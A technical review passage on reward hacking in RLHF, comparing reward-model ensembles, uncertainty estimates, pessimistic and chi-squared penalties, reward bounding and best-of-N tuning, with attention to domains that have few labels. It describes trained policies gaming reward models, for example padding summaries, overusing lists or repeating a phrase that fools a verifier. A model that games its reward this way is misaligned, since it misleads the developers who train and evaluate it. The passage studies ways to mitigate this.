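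This is direct evidence from a deployed system that a larger weight increases optimization pressure on a reward and can make hacking more visible. The reward model had looked reliable beforehand, because its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with actual reaction rates across ten earlier models. But none of those models had been optimized for Love reactions, so the correlation could not show how the reward model would behave under that pressure.

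The evidence of harm is less direct. The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, and Han and colleagues note that more weight on Love leaves less optimization for other goals. Some helpfulness could therefore have been lost even with a perfect Love reward. Users did leave more hearts, so the policy had not merely exploited errors in the model that predicted them. The researchers trained only one policy at each weight and never varied the reward's reliability, so the comparison cannot show whether the same weight would have done less damage with a better reward model.

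## Trials of ensembles and other uncertainty estimates

A single score doesn't show how reliable it is. If a reward model also produced an uncertainty estimate, a developer could optimize less strongly for doubtful scores, or wait to give a domain a large weight until its scores were more reliable. Both uses depend on the estimated uncertainty being high where the reward model is wrong.

### Lack of data and disagreement among people

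*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, which for a reward model mostly means disagreement among people.

Suppose 60% of qualified labelers prefer answer A to answer B. With ten labels, we can estimate that share only to between about 30% and 90%, while 1,000 labels narrow the range to between 57% and 63%. The extra labels remove most of the epistemic uncertainty, but the labelers still disagree just as much.

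In a summarization test, Gleave and Irving used a budget of 4,096 labels on the comparisons where the reward model's prediction was closest to even, and did no better than by choosing comparisons at random. They suspect that people disagree on many of these comparisons. A near-even prediction is therefore a weaker reason to collect labels than the Bradley-Terry formula implies.

A reward model can also be unable to represent the right answer, no matter how many labels it is trained on. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests uncertainty estimates in a learned simulator for robots, treats this as a separate source of error that disagreement among several copies of a model does not measure.

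### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined the scores of *k* models in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

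The minimum and the variance penalty are pessimistic because they give uncertain responses a lower reward. The table shows the rules applied to three answers to one prompt, with λ set to 0.5, which worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests.

| Answer | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
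| Flawed, models disagree | 7, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Flawed, models share an error | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the disputed answer below the sound one. The mean still ranks it above the sound one, but by a much smaller margin than the model that scored it 7. All three rules rank the answer with the shared error highest, about 2 points above the sound answer.

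A domain weight magnifies whatever ranking the ensemble produces. If w/β is 1, the best policy raises the probability of the answer with the shared error, relative to the sound one, by a factor of 7.4. If w/β is 3, the factor is about 400 under any of the rules. Under the minimum rule, the same increase in w/β helps with the disputed answer, lowering its relative probability by a factor of about 220 instead of 6.

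The order of operations also matters with the variance penalty. Tripling the disputed answer's combined score changes it from −0.4 to −1.2. Tripling each model's score first multiplies the mean by 3 but the variance by 9, which gives −21.6. A developer who weights the individual scores therefore makes the penalty three times as large relative to the mean.

Taking the minimum also fails when one model's scores are lower across a whole domain. Comparisons train only the difference between two answers' scores, so one model may score every Swahili answer 10 points lower than the others do. The minimum then always comes from that model, and the ensemble gives no more protection than a single reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reduce this problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The term may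 help less in a rare domain, which has few training pairs.

### How much ensembles reduced reward hacking

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of test as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 general instructions, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five smaller proxy reward models on the same labels, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer.

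With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final true score above that of an average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without visibly lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the score.

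If the larger reward model and the proxies share a bias that people would object to, such as favoring long answers, the test counts that bias as quality. The experiment can therefore show that ensembles remove errors that differ between members, but it provides little evidence about errors that all reward models share.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors directly. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, assisting users in conversation and writing factually consistent news summaries. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. Some ensembles combined five models with different pretraining seeds, and others combined five fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model.

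On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But their choices differed under optimization, where two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate the responses that one of them had chosen.

A larger evaluator rated Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n above the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time when the choice used a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with a mean ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also gave the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence in reinforcement learning. On the factual summaries, both kinds of ensemble helped only a little.

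Even the more diverse ensembles failed to prevent several hacks:

| Task | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Conversation | To answer in lists, in about 50% of responses compared with 8% of the labeled answers |
| Reddit summaries | To write summaries twice as long and copy longer passages from the post |
| Factual news summaries | To write shorter summaries with fewer numbers |

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. The labelers had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but optimization greatly exaggerated that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

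Their results also cast doubt on the value of a cautious rule. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, got a similar result on school mathematics, where an answer key gives the true reward. They used five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. Choosing by the mean gave a correct answer on 10.0% of prompts, and choosing by the minimum or the variance penalty gave one on 10.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using all five models improved on an average single model by 2.8 points. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 37% of prompts, so every rule missed most of the prompts where it could have chosen a correct answer.

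### Why sparse data may hide the errors

Afrin and Shihab describe each model's error on a response as *c* + *u*, where all members share *c* and each has its own *u*. If these parts are independent, then for *J* models

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement, the variance among the members' scores, depends only on *u*. Adding members reduces the effect of *u* but not of *c*. The table applies this to the rare domain in the earlier Gaussian example, where each model's error has a standard deviation of 1.5. The correlation is the fraction of the error variance that all five models share.

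| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error | Overestimation, w/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 4.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.89 | 5.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 6.75 |

As the reward models in an ensemble share more of their error, they overestimate reward more and disagree less, so their disagreement gives less warning. Highly correlated errors are realistic. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models reduced error only as much as 1.5 independent ones would have.

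Scores alone cannot reveal an error that every model in an ensemble shares. Suppose all five models give a response 4 points. The response may be worth 4, or it may be worth 0.5, with every model overrating it by 3.5. A developer needs outside evidence of quality to tell these cases apart. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of *n* unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable true reward at a rate of 1/√n. It also warns that models built on the same base model may "herd" towards the same flawed preferences, which limits the benefit of adding more of them.

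Sparse labels could make such herding more likely. The members of an ensemble usually start from one pretrained network, which turns each response into a list of numerical features. Training can adjust these features and learn which ones matter in a domain if there are plenty of labels for it. When there are very few, the members keep the pretrained features and score them largely by what they learned in other domains. If the network gives good and bad Bodo answers nearly the same features, no final layer can separate them, and the members may agree closely while their accuracy is near chance.

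Disagreement can then mislead, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose every member has learned from labels in other domains that a confident tone is worth 1 point, when in the rare domain it is worth nothing. Each member averages this inherited value, weighted as 100 labels, with its own random resample of the rare domain's *n* labels. If individual labels have a standard deviation of 5, the inherited error is 100/(n + 100), and the standard deviation among members is about 5√n/(n + 100).

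| Labels in the rare domain | Inherited error, shared by all members | Disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The ensemble members disagree with each other as much with 1,000 labels as with 10, but their shared error is ten times larger with 10. Collecting the first 100 labels halves the shared error but raises disagreement, so a developer who tracked only disagreement would conclude that the labels had made the reward model worse.

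The members of real ensembles also start with different random final layers, so they disagree somewhat even without labels. But that disagreement is limited to features that the shared network represents. In the robot simulator of *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, the spread among five output layers on one network was much smaller than their errors. With five separately trained networks, the spread was about twice as close to the size of the error. But the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters, and the experiment was too small to confirm the gain at equal size.

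Separate pretraining may not solve the problem for a small language either. Eisenstein and colleagues drew all their pretraining text from one collection. If such a collection contains little Bodo, every ensemble member will be weak in Bodo, whatever its random seed. None of these experiments varied the number of labels in a single domain, so the link between sparse labels and shared errors remains an inference.

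### How well disagreement finds the errors

To measure this, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on their full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset, with labels drawn from those predictions, so they knew exactly how much of the uncertainty was aleatoric. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. Disagreement somewhat helped predict error, but many confident predictions were wrong.

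The correlation rose modestly with more members and with larger models. Using disagreement to choose which examples to label did no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

The ensembles predicted well how often people would prefer one summary to another. They were tested separately on Reddit posts, which supplied the training data, and on news articles, which did not. Calibration is rarely measured outside the training domain, but these tests concern total uncertainty, which can match a model's overall error rate without showing which predictions are wrong.

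*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty, including ensembles that share a frozen network and ensembles that adjust all its layers. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. This fits the view that a poor shared representation limits the uncertainty estimate as well as the score.

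These methods put well-calibrated upper and lower limits on preference probabilities, with average errors below 0.01 on RewardBench, a general test set. That average could hide a large failure in a language that makes up 1% of the comparisons. The comparison of methods also did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show which method best prevents hacking.

### Estimates from a single reward model

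Running five large reward models throughout training is expensive. AdvPO, the method of Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimates uncertainty from the last layer of one reward model. If *e* is the list of features that the model computes for a response, the uncertainty is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

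The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, and *b* and λ are constants. *U* is small when the data contain many responses with similar features. For example, suppose that *b* and λ are 1 and that responses of one kind share a feature that no others have. *U* is about 0.01 if the data contain 10,000 such responses, 0.1 if they contain 100, and 1 if they contain none.

*U* takes little compute, but it measures coverage only in the reward model's own features. If the network represents Bodo answers much like English ones, the English data will make *U* small for Bodo too. The formula also doesn't use the labels, so careless labeling in a domain has no direct effect on *U*.

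The researchers tested the estimate on conversation and on Reddit summaries, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward and a 7-billion-parameter model as the proxy. On both tasks, *U* grew as the gap between proxy and true reward grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models failed to track the gap on summaries, and using five did not help.

AdvPO then trains the policy against the least favorable final layer that the uncertainty allows. It compares the policy's answers with a set of reference answers to avoid being too cautious. On summaries, judges preferred AdvPO's answers 75% of the time and those of ordinary reinforcement learning 18% of the time. Much of that lead came from the reference answers, because it shrank to 55% to 39% when ordinary training used them too. Without reference answers, training with a penalty based on *U* subtracted from each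 score beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 50% to 30% on summaries and by 33.5% to 27% on conversation.

InfoRM measures distance from the starting policy instead of distance from the labeled data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each response into features that retain only what helps predict preferences. They then compute how far a new response lies from the responses that the policy gave before reinforcement learning:

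$$D^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here *z* is the compressed response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier responses. A response counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur by chance less than, say, 1% of the time. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers, while normal responses stayed close to the earlier ones. A developer can therefore use the share of outliers to decide when to stop training.

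This method needs no labels in the rare domain, because a developer can sample as many early responses as needed. But it detects only changes from the starting policy, so it would miss a phrase that the reward model scores too highly if the starting policy already uses that phrase in 5% of its answers. Computing μ and Σ separately for each domain would also help. Otherwise, a language that makes up 1% of the responses might look like an outlier before training begins, or widen the range that counts as normal.

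*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of likely rewards and adjusts the range on held-out data so that it contains, for example, 90% of the observed rewards. GRPO then gives less influence to responses with wide ranges. In the paper's illustration, a padded answer with a score of 20 gets an advantage of +1.66, while a good answer with a score of 8 gets −0.15. A wide range around the padded answer's score would shrink its advantage.

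The basic guarantee assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less true as training proceeds. It also applies only on average, so ranges that contain 91% of rewards in common domains and none in a domain with 1% of the data still meet a 90% target. A stronger result covers individual responses, but it assumes that the model has learned the distribution of rewards accurately, which is doubtful where data are sparse.

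*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers the reward when the members of an ensemble disagree or when annotators do. This reduced hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators. The method relies on reward errors being large only where uncertainty is high, so it fails when the ensemble members or annotators all make the same mistake. It also reduces learning where people disagree, so in a domain where reasonable people differ, it could cancel the extra weight a developer chose to give that domain. For example, a domain weight of 3 and a reliability weight of one third leave the reward unchanged.

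In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) get some of the benefit of an ensemble without estimating uncertainty. They copy parts of a network into eight "experts", train them on preferences and average their parameters into one reward model. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the best version ranked 57.6% of helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with 44.6% for an ordinary reward model and 55.0% for the mean of an ensemble. During reinforcement learning, the true score still fell after its peak but ended well above the ordinary model's. All the experts start as copies of the same layers, so averaging them is unlikely to remove an error already in those layers.

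The tests of these methods give a developer little information about any particular domain.

| Method | What it measures | Evidence by domain |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | Distance from the labeled responses | Compared with reward error separately on conversation and summaries |
| InfoRM | Distance from the starting policy's responses | Hacked responses stood out on 15 datasets; this does not test calibration |
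| Pan and colleagues | Range of likely rewards | Calibration on three general preference datasets |
| Singha | Disagreement among models and among annotators | No language domains |
| Fu and Xue | Nothing; the output is a single score | Accuracy on three preference datasets, no calibration |

AdvPO's test comes closest to what a developer needs, but both of its domains had ample labels. A stricter test would remove most of the labels from one domain in a mixture, train a single reward model on what remains, and check whether the uncertainty estimate in that domain rose in line with the error.

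### Reading disagreement in a rare domain

When ensemble members strongly disagree about how to rank the answers to a prompt, some of them must be wrong. A developer should first subtract each model's average score for the prompt, because differences in overall level inflate disagreement without affecting the ranking. If disagreement remains high, having several people label the same answers shows whether more data would help. If those people agree with each other, the problem is probably too few labels or a poor representation of the domain. If they also disagree, much of the uncertainty is aleatoric. In either case, a large domain weight is risky with a single reward model and less risky with a rule that penalizes the disputed answers.

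Low disagreement is harder to interpret, because the ensemble may be well trained or its members may make the same errors. Agreement is more reassuring after 10,000 labeled comparisons in a domain than after ten, but trusted labels are better evidence. A reward model that guesses will rank 60 or more of 100 pairs correctly only about 3% of the time, so even a small expert-labeled set can show that an ensemble is close to chance even though its members agree.

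Such a set cannot rule out rare exploits. On the mathematics task, Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful guarantee about the worst of many sampled responses would require roughly 100,000 pairs. A few hundred labels are more useful on the policy's latest high-scoring answers.

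## Trials of conservative objectives

A conservative objective limits how much unreliable reward scores influence the policy. It can lower uncertain scores or increase the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Both methods may protect a rare domain from the worst scoring errors, but they may also limit real improvement there, because uncertain scores are most common where labels are few.

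### Why coverage of one good policy is enough

Pessimism ranks policies by a lower confidence bound, a value that true reward is unlikely to fall below. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of known features. They fit the weights to human comparisons, collect all the weights that fit nearly as well, and value each policy using the weights in that set that give it the lowest reward. This value is the estimated reward minus a margin, which is large when few comparisons involve the features of the policy's responses. The lowest score from an ensemble of reward models is a rougher version of the same bound.

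Suppose a well-studied answer has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a margin of 0.1, and an unusual answer has an estimate of 1.5 with a margin of 1.2. Ordinary training pushes the policy toward the unusual answer because its estimate is higher. Pessimistic training first subtracts the margin from each estimate, which leaves 0.9 for the well-studied answer and 0.3 for the unusual one, so it pushes the policy toward the well-studied answer.

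To see what this guarantees, write J(π) for a policy's true reward, Ĵ(π) for the estimate and b(π) for the margin, and assume that every estimate is within its margin of the truth. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound, and π\* any good policy. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - b(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - b(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - 2\,b(\pi^*)$$

With pessimism, the loss depends only on how well the data cover π\*. Without it, the loss can be as large as b(π\*) + b(π̂), and picking the highest estimate favors policies that the data cover badly, so an ordinary method needs data covering every policy it might choose. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which the ordinary method loses at least 0.1 in average reward however many comparisons it uses, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root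 of the number of comparisons.

This guarantee is weaker for a rare domain. If the domain's features appear in no other domain, having a hundredth as many comparisons makes the margin ten times as wide. If a good policy would improve true reward by 0.5, pessimism guarantees a gain of at least 0.3 with a margin of 0.1, but no gain with a margin of 1. The guarantee also applies only to the average over prompts, so a domain with 1% of the prompts could lose a full point while the average fell by only 0.01.

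The argument also depends on some setting of the weights giving the true reward. A reward model that represents good and bad Bodo answers almost identically has no such setting, and its lower bounds could be wrong no matter how far below its estimates they are.

### A higher price for rare responses

Exact lower bounds are hard to compute for large networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty does part of the job, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak. They measure coverage with

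$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A low C means good coverage. If a policy always gives a response that the reference model gives once in 1,000 attempts, C is 1,000 and the KL divergence is 6.9. If the reference model gives that response once in a million attempts, C is a million, but the KL divergence is only 13.8.

C limits how much a reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away from the reference model. If ε² is the mean squared error on the reference model's responses, the average error on another policy's responses is at most ε√C, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. With ε at 0.1 and C at 1,000, the average error could be as large as 3.2.

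Now subtract βC from the estimated reward. The policy that training selects may be overrated by up to ε√C, but it also pays βC, and the difference between these never exceeds ε²/(4β). Its own coverage therefore drops out of the bound:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \beta\, C^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

A large β discourages good but unusual responses, while a small β lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors. The best choice, β = ε/(2√C), makes the right-hand side 2ε√C, where C is measured at π\*.

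This is a simplified version of the argument. The published theorem covers reward differences learned from *n* comparisons, and with a well-chosen β it gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *R* is the range of the true reward, *V* limits the reward differences that a candidate policy can imply, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and ≲ omits a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of a good policy by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the ratio of the good policy's C to the number of comparisons.

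If we hold the permitted loss fixed, C must shrink in proportion to *n*. Suppose the common domain has enough data for the policy to move safely to responses that the reference model gives once in 1,000 attempts. In a domain with a hundredth as many comparisons, the policy could then move safely only to responses that the reference model gives about once in ten attempts. This is a severe restriction in a domain where good answers are already rare.

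The theorem relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, such as those of a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### What the chi-squared penalty changes

C is the chi-squared divergence from the reference model, up to a constant shift and scale. With this penalty, a response's probability rises roughly in proportion to its score, rather than exponentially as with a KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the method of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, which combines both penalties, can multiply a response's probability by at most 11. A KL penalty alone allows a factor of about 22,000. A reward weight of 3 raises these limits to 31 and about 10 trillion.

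The earlier example of a phrase that always fools the verifier shows the effect. The reference policy is right 2% of the time, and about 5% of its responses contain the phrase. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by (r − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each row of the table triples the reward weight.

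| w/β | Right answers, KL penalty | Right answers, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 10% |
| 15 | 8% | 27% |
| 45 | 0.5% | 23% |
| 135 | nearly 0% | 10% |

The same w/β gives penalties of different strengths in the two columns, so it is fairer to compare the peaks, which are 18% for KL and 27% for chi-squared. The chi-squared policy also tolerates a much wider range of weights. But even at its peak, it gives the phrase in 73% of responses, because the penalty contains no information about which rewarded responses are wrong.

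Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested their method against Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a fixed baseline, and each win rate is an average over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | Win rate, chi-squared method | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
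| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods performed about equally well at their best settings, so the benefit is greater tolerance of a bad setting. That could matter for a rare domain, because cutting β from 0.05 to 0.005 has the same effect on DPO's ideal policy as giving the reward a weight of 10. However, the trial covered a single domain with fixed comparisons, and the policy never wrote new responses for a reward model to score.

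### How many responses to sample

Coverage also limits best-of-N sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that its loss relative to a good policy is at most about

$$\frac{R\, C^{\pi^*} \ln(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

Drawing more responses makes a good one more likely, which shrinks the fraction. But it also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad response, which increases the square root. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3).

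With R = 1 and C = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best N is about 100 when ε is 0.01. In a domain with a hundredth of the comparisons, ε might be 0.1, which would lower the best N to about 22. If a developer drew 100 responses there too, the square-root term would rise to 1, the full range of the reward.

Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that every selection method loses at least a quarter of ε√C in the worst case. Their alternative achieves this rate, which best-of-N generally does not. It draws a batch of responses, uses their scores to estimate λ, then accepts new responses with probability proportional to (r − λ)/β. On school mathematics with an open reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the alternative's accuracy did not decline.

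The alternative needs a β proportional to ε/√C, so a domain with ten times the error needs ten times the penalty. A reward weight of 3, however, cuts the effective penalty to a third. If a developer kept the common domain's β and added that weight, the effective penalty would be one-thirtieth of the recommended value. By the simplified bound above, the possible loss would be eight times as large as with the best β.

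A developer can also estimate directly where true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward of best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. It may rise and then fall, or fall from the start, in which case the best N is 1. The paper's tuning method finds the peak using responses with both proxy and true rewards. A developer would need such responses from the rare domain, because a peak found on pooled data would mostly reflect the common domains.

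### How penalties and domain weights interact

A reward weight *w* makes the policy train as if its KL coefficient were β/w, so multiplying the coefficient by *w* cancels the extra pressure and restores the original optimum for each prompt. With β at 0.04 and a weight of 3, the developer would raise the domain's coefficient to 0.12. In the Gaussian example, this reduces overestimation in the rare domain from 6.75 to 2.25, but it also reduces the true gain from 3 to 1. The domain still gets a larger share of the updates, which may be all the developer wanted. The same cancellation works for a chi-squared penalty.

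Subtracting a fixed amount *u* from every score in a domain, to express doubt about the whole domain, has no effect in GRPO because the group average also falls by *u*. If four Swahili responses score 5, 3, 2 and 2, subtracting 2 from each leaves their differences from the average at +2, 0, −1 and −1. The standard deviation also stays the same, so dividing by it gives the same result as before. The exact optimum does not change either, because the normalizing factor Z(x) absorbs the constant.

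To account for doubt about a whole domain, training must therefore adjust either the domain's weight, after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, or its KL coefficient. A penalty on individual responses can still work if it varies within the group, but if it falls only on responses written in Swahili, the policy can avoid it by switching to English.

Zhu and colleagues address a related problem by measuring uncertainty relative to a reference response. Only the difference in reward between two responses affects which one the policy should prefer, and that difference can be fairly certain even when each response's absolute reward is very uncertain. This can happen when both responses in every comparison share a feature, because the comparisons then never test how that feature affects reward.

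### Bounding the reward

A simpler precaution is to cap what any response can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference response and apply the logistic function σ:

$$r_{\text{bounded}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reward is the predicted chance that a person prefers the new response to the reference. A response that scores 2 points above the reference earns 0.88, and one that scores 8 points above it earns 0.9997. The higher-scoring response still earns more, but the gap is 0.12 points instead of 6.

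The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model for one pass over the prompts with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Another language model then compared the trained model's responses with those of the starting model. The win rates are adjusted for response length.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against the starting model |
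|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Standardize with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Regularize the reward model's training | 0% |
| Train a separate output for length | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centered score | 47.6% |
| Average the parameters of several reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
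| Sigmoid of the centered score | 70.8% |

These differences are large, partly because the comparison uses a fixed stopping point, by which ordinary training had already collapsed. An earlier checkpoint would have made several methods look better. Clipping also bounds the reward at any moment, but it failed, perhaps because its limits rose with the running mean.

Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no critic. They take this as support for their hypothesis that a more stable critic is an important source of the benefit. GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which may undo some of the bounding. For example, bounding turns scores of 6, 7 and 8 above the reference into 0.9975, 0.9991 and 0.9997, but their standard deviation is so small that the advantages are −1.4, +0.4 and +1.0. Without bounding, they would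 be −1.2, 0 and +1.2.

Applying a domain weight of 3 to the bounded reward raises its cap from 1 to 3. Bounding can also hurt a rare domain more than a common one. If the starting model is weak in a language, a policy may have a lot of real improvement to make there, but the bounded reward increases more slowly as answers move further above the reference. It rises by 0.15 when an answer goes from 1 to 2 points above the reference, but by only 0.01 when it goes from 4 to 5.

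### Discounting fragile updates

A scoring error that flips the sign of a response's advantage makes GRPO push the policy in the wrong direction. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip each sign:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}, \qquad \tilde A_j = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right) A_j$$

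A_j is the response's advantage without GRPO's division, h_j is the list of features the reward model computes for that response, and h̄ is the average of these features over the group. The method trains on Ã_j, the least favorable advantage when the final layer may change by up to ε. Here ε measures the size of that change, not the reward error above.

Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5 and ε is 0.2. If the first response's features are a distance of 1 from the group average, Δ is 0.5 and its advantage shrinks to 0.3. If the second response's distance is 4, Δ is 0.125 and its advantage becomes −0.3. The method lets the advantage fall below zero, so training discourages this response even though its score was above average.

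The method had the highest win rate in most settings when tested on Reddit summaries and general instructions against alternatives that included an ensemble and AdvPO. The tests used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, with a larger reward model as the judge. The method needs neither extra reward models nor the original preference data.

That convenience has a drawback in sparse domains, because Δ_j does not include the number of labels. The advantage is the product of the final layer's weights and the difference in features, so Δ_j depends only on the size of the weights and the angle between them and that difference. A reward model that learned from other domains to reward a confident tone could produce a large Δ for confident answers in a domain where it has no labels.

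The order of operations matters here too, and the developer should apply the weight after the discount. Multiplying the rewards by 3 before computing Δ makes every response in the domain look three times as robust. With ε fixed, the second response's advantage would then be +0.7 instead of −0.3.

### Staying within the data

Some methods rule out poorly covered responses instead of penalizing them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) modifies the value function, which predicts the reward that will follow each step of a response, by lowering the value of steps that the behavior policy, the model behind the training data, would not take. The policy then learns to avoid those steps, so the reward model rarely scores unfamiliar responses. The paper proves that the resulting policy stays within the behavior policy's support.

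Ono and colleagues used this method as a baseline, and their own method beat it in most settings. As in the ensemble trials, this kind of test cannot reveal errors that the judge shares with the proxy.

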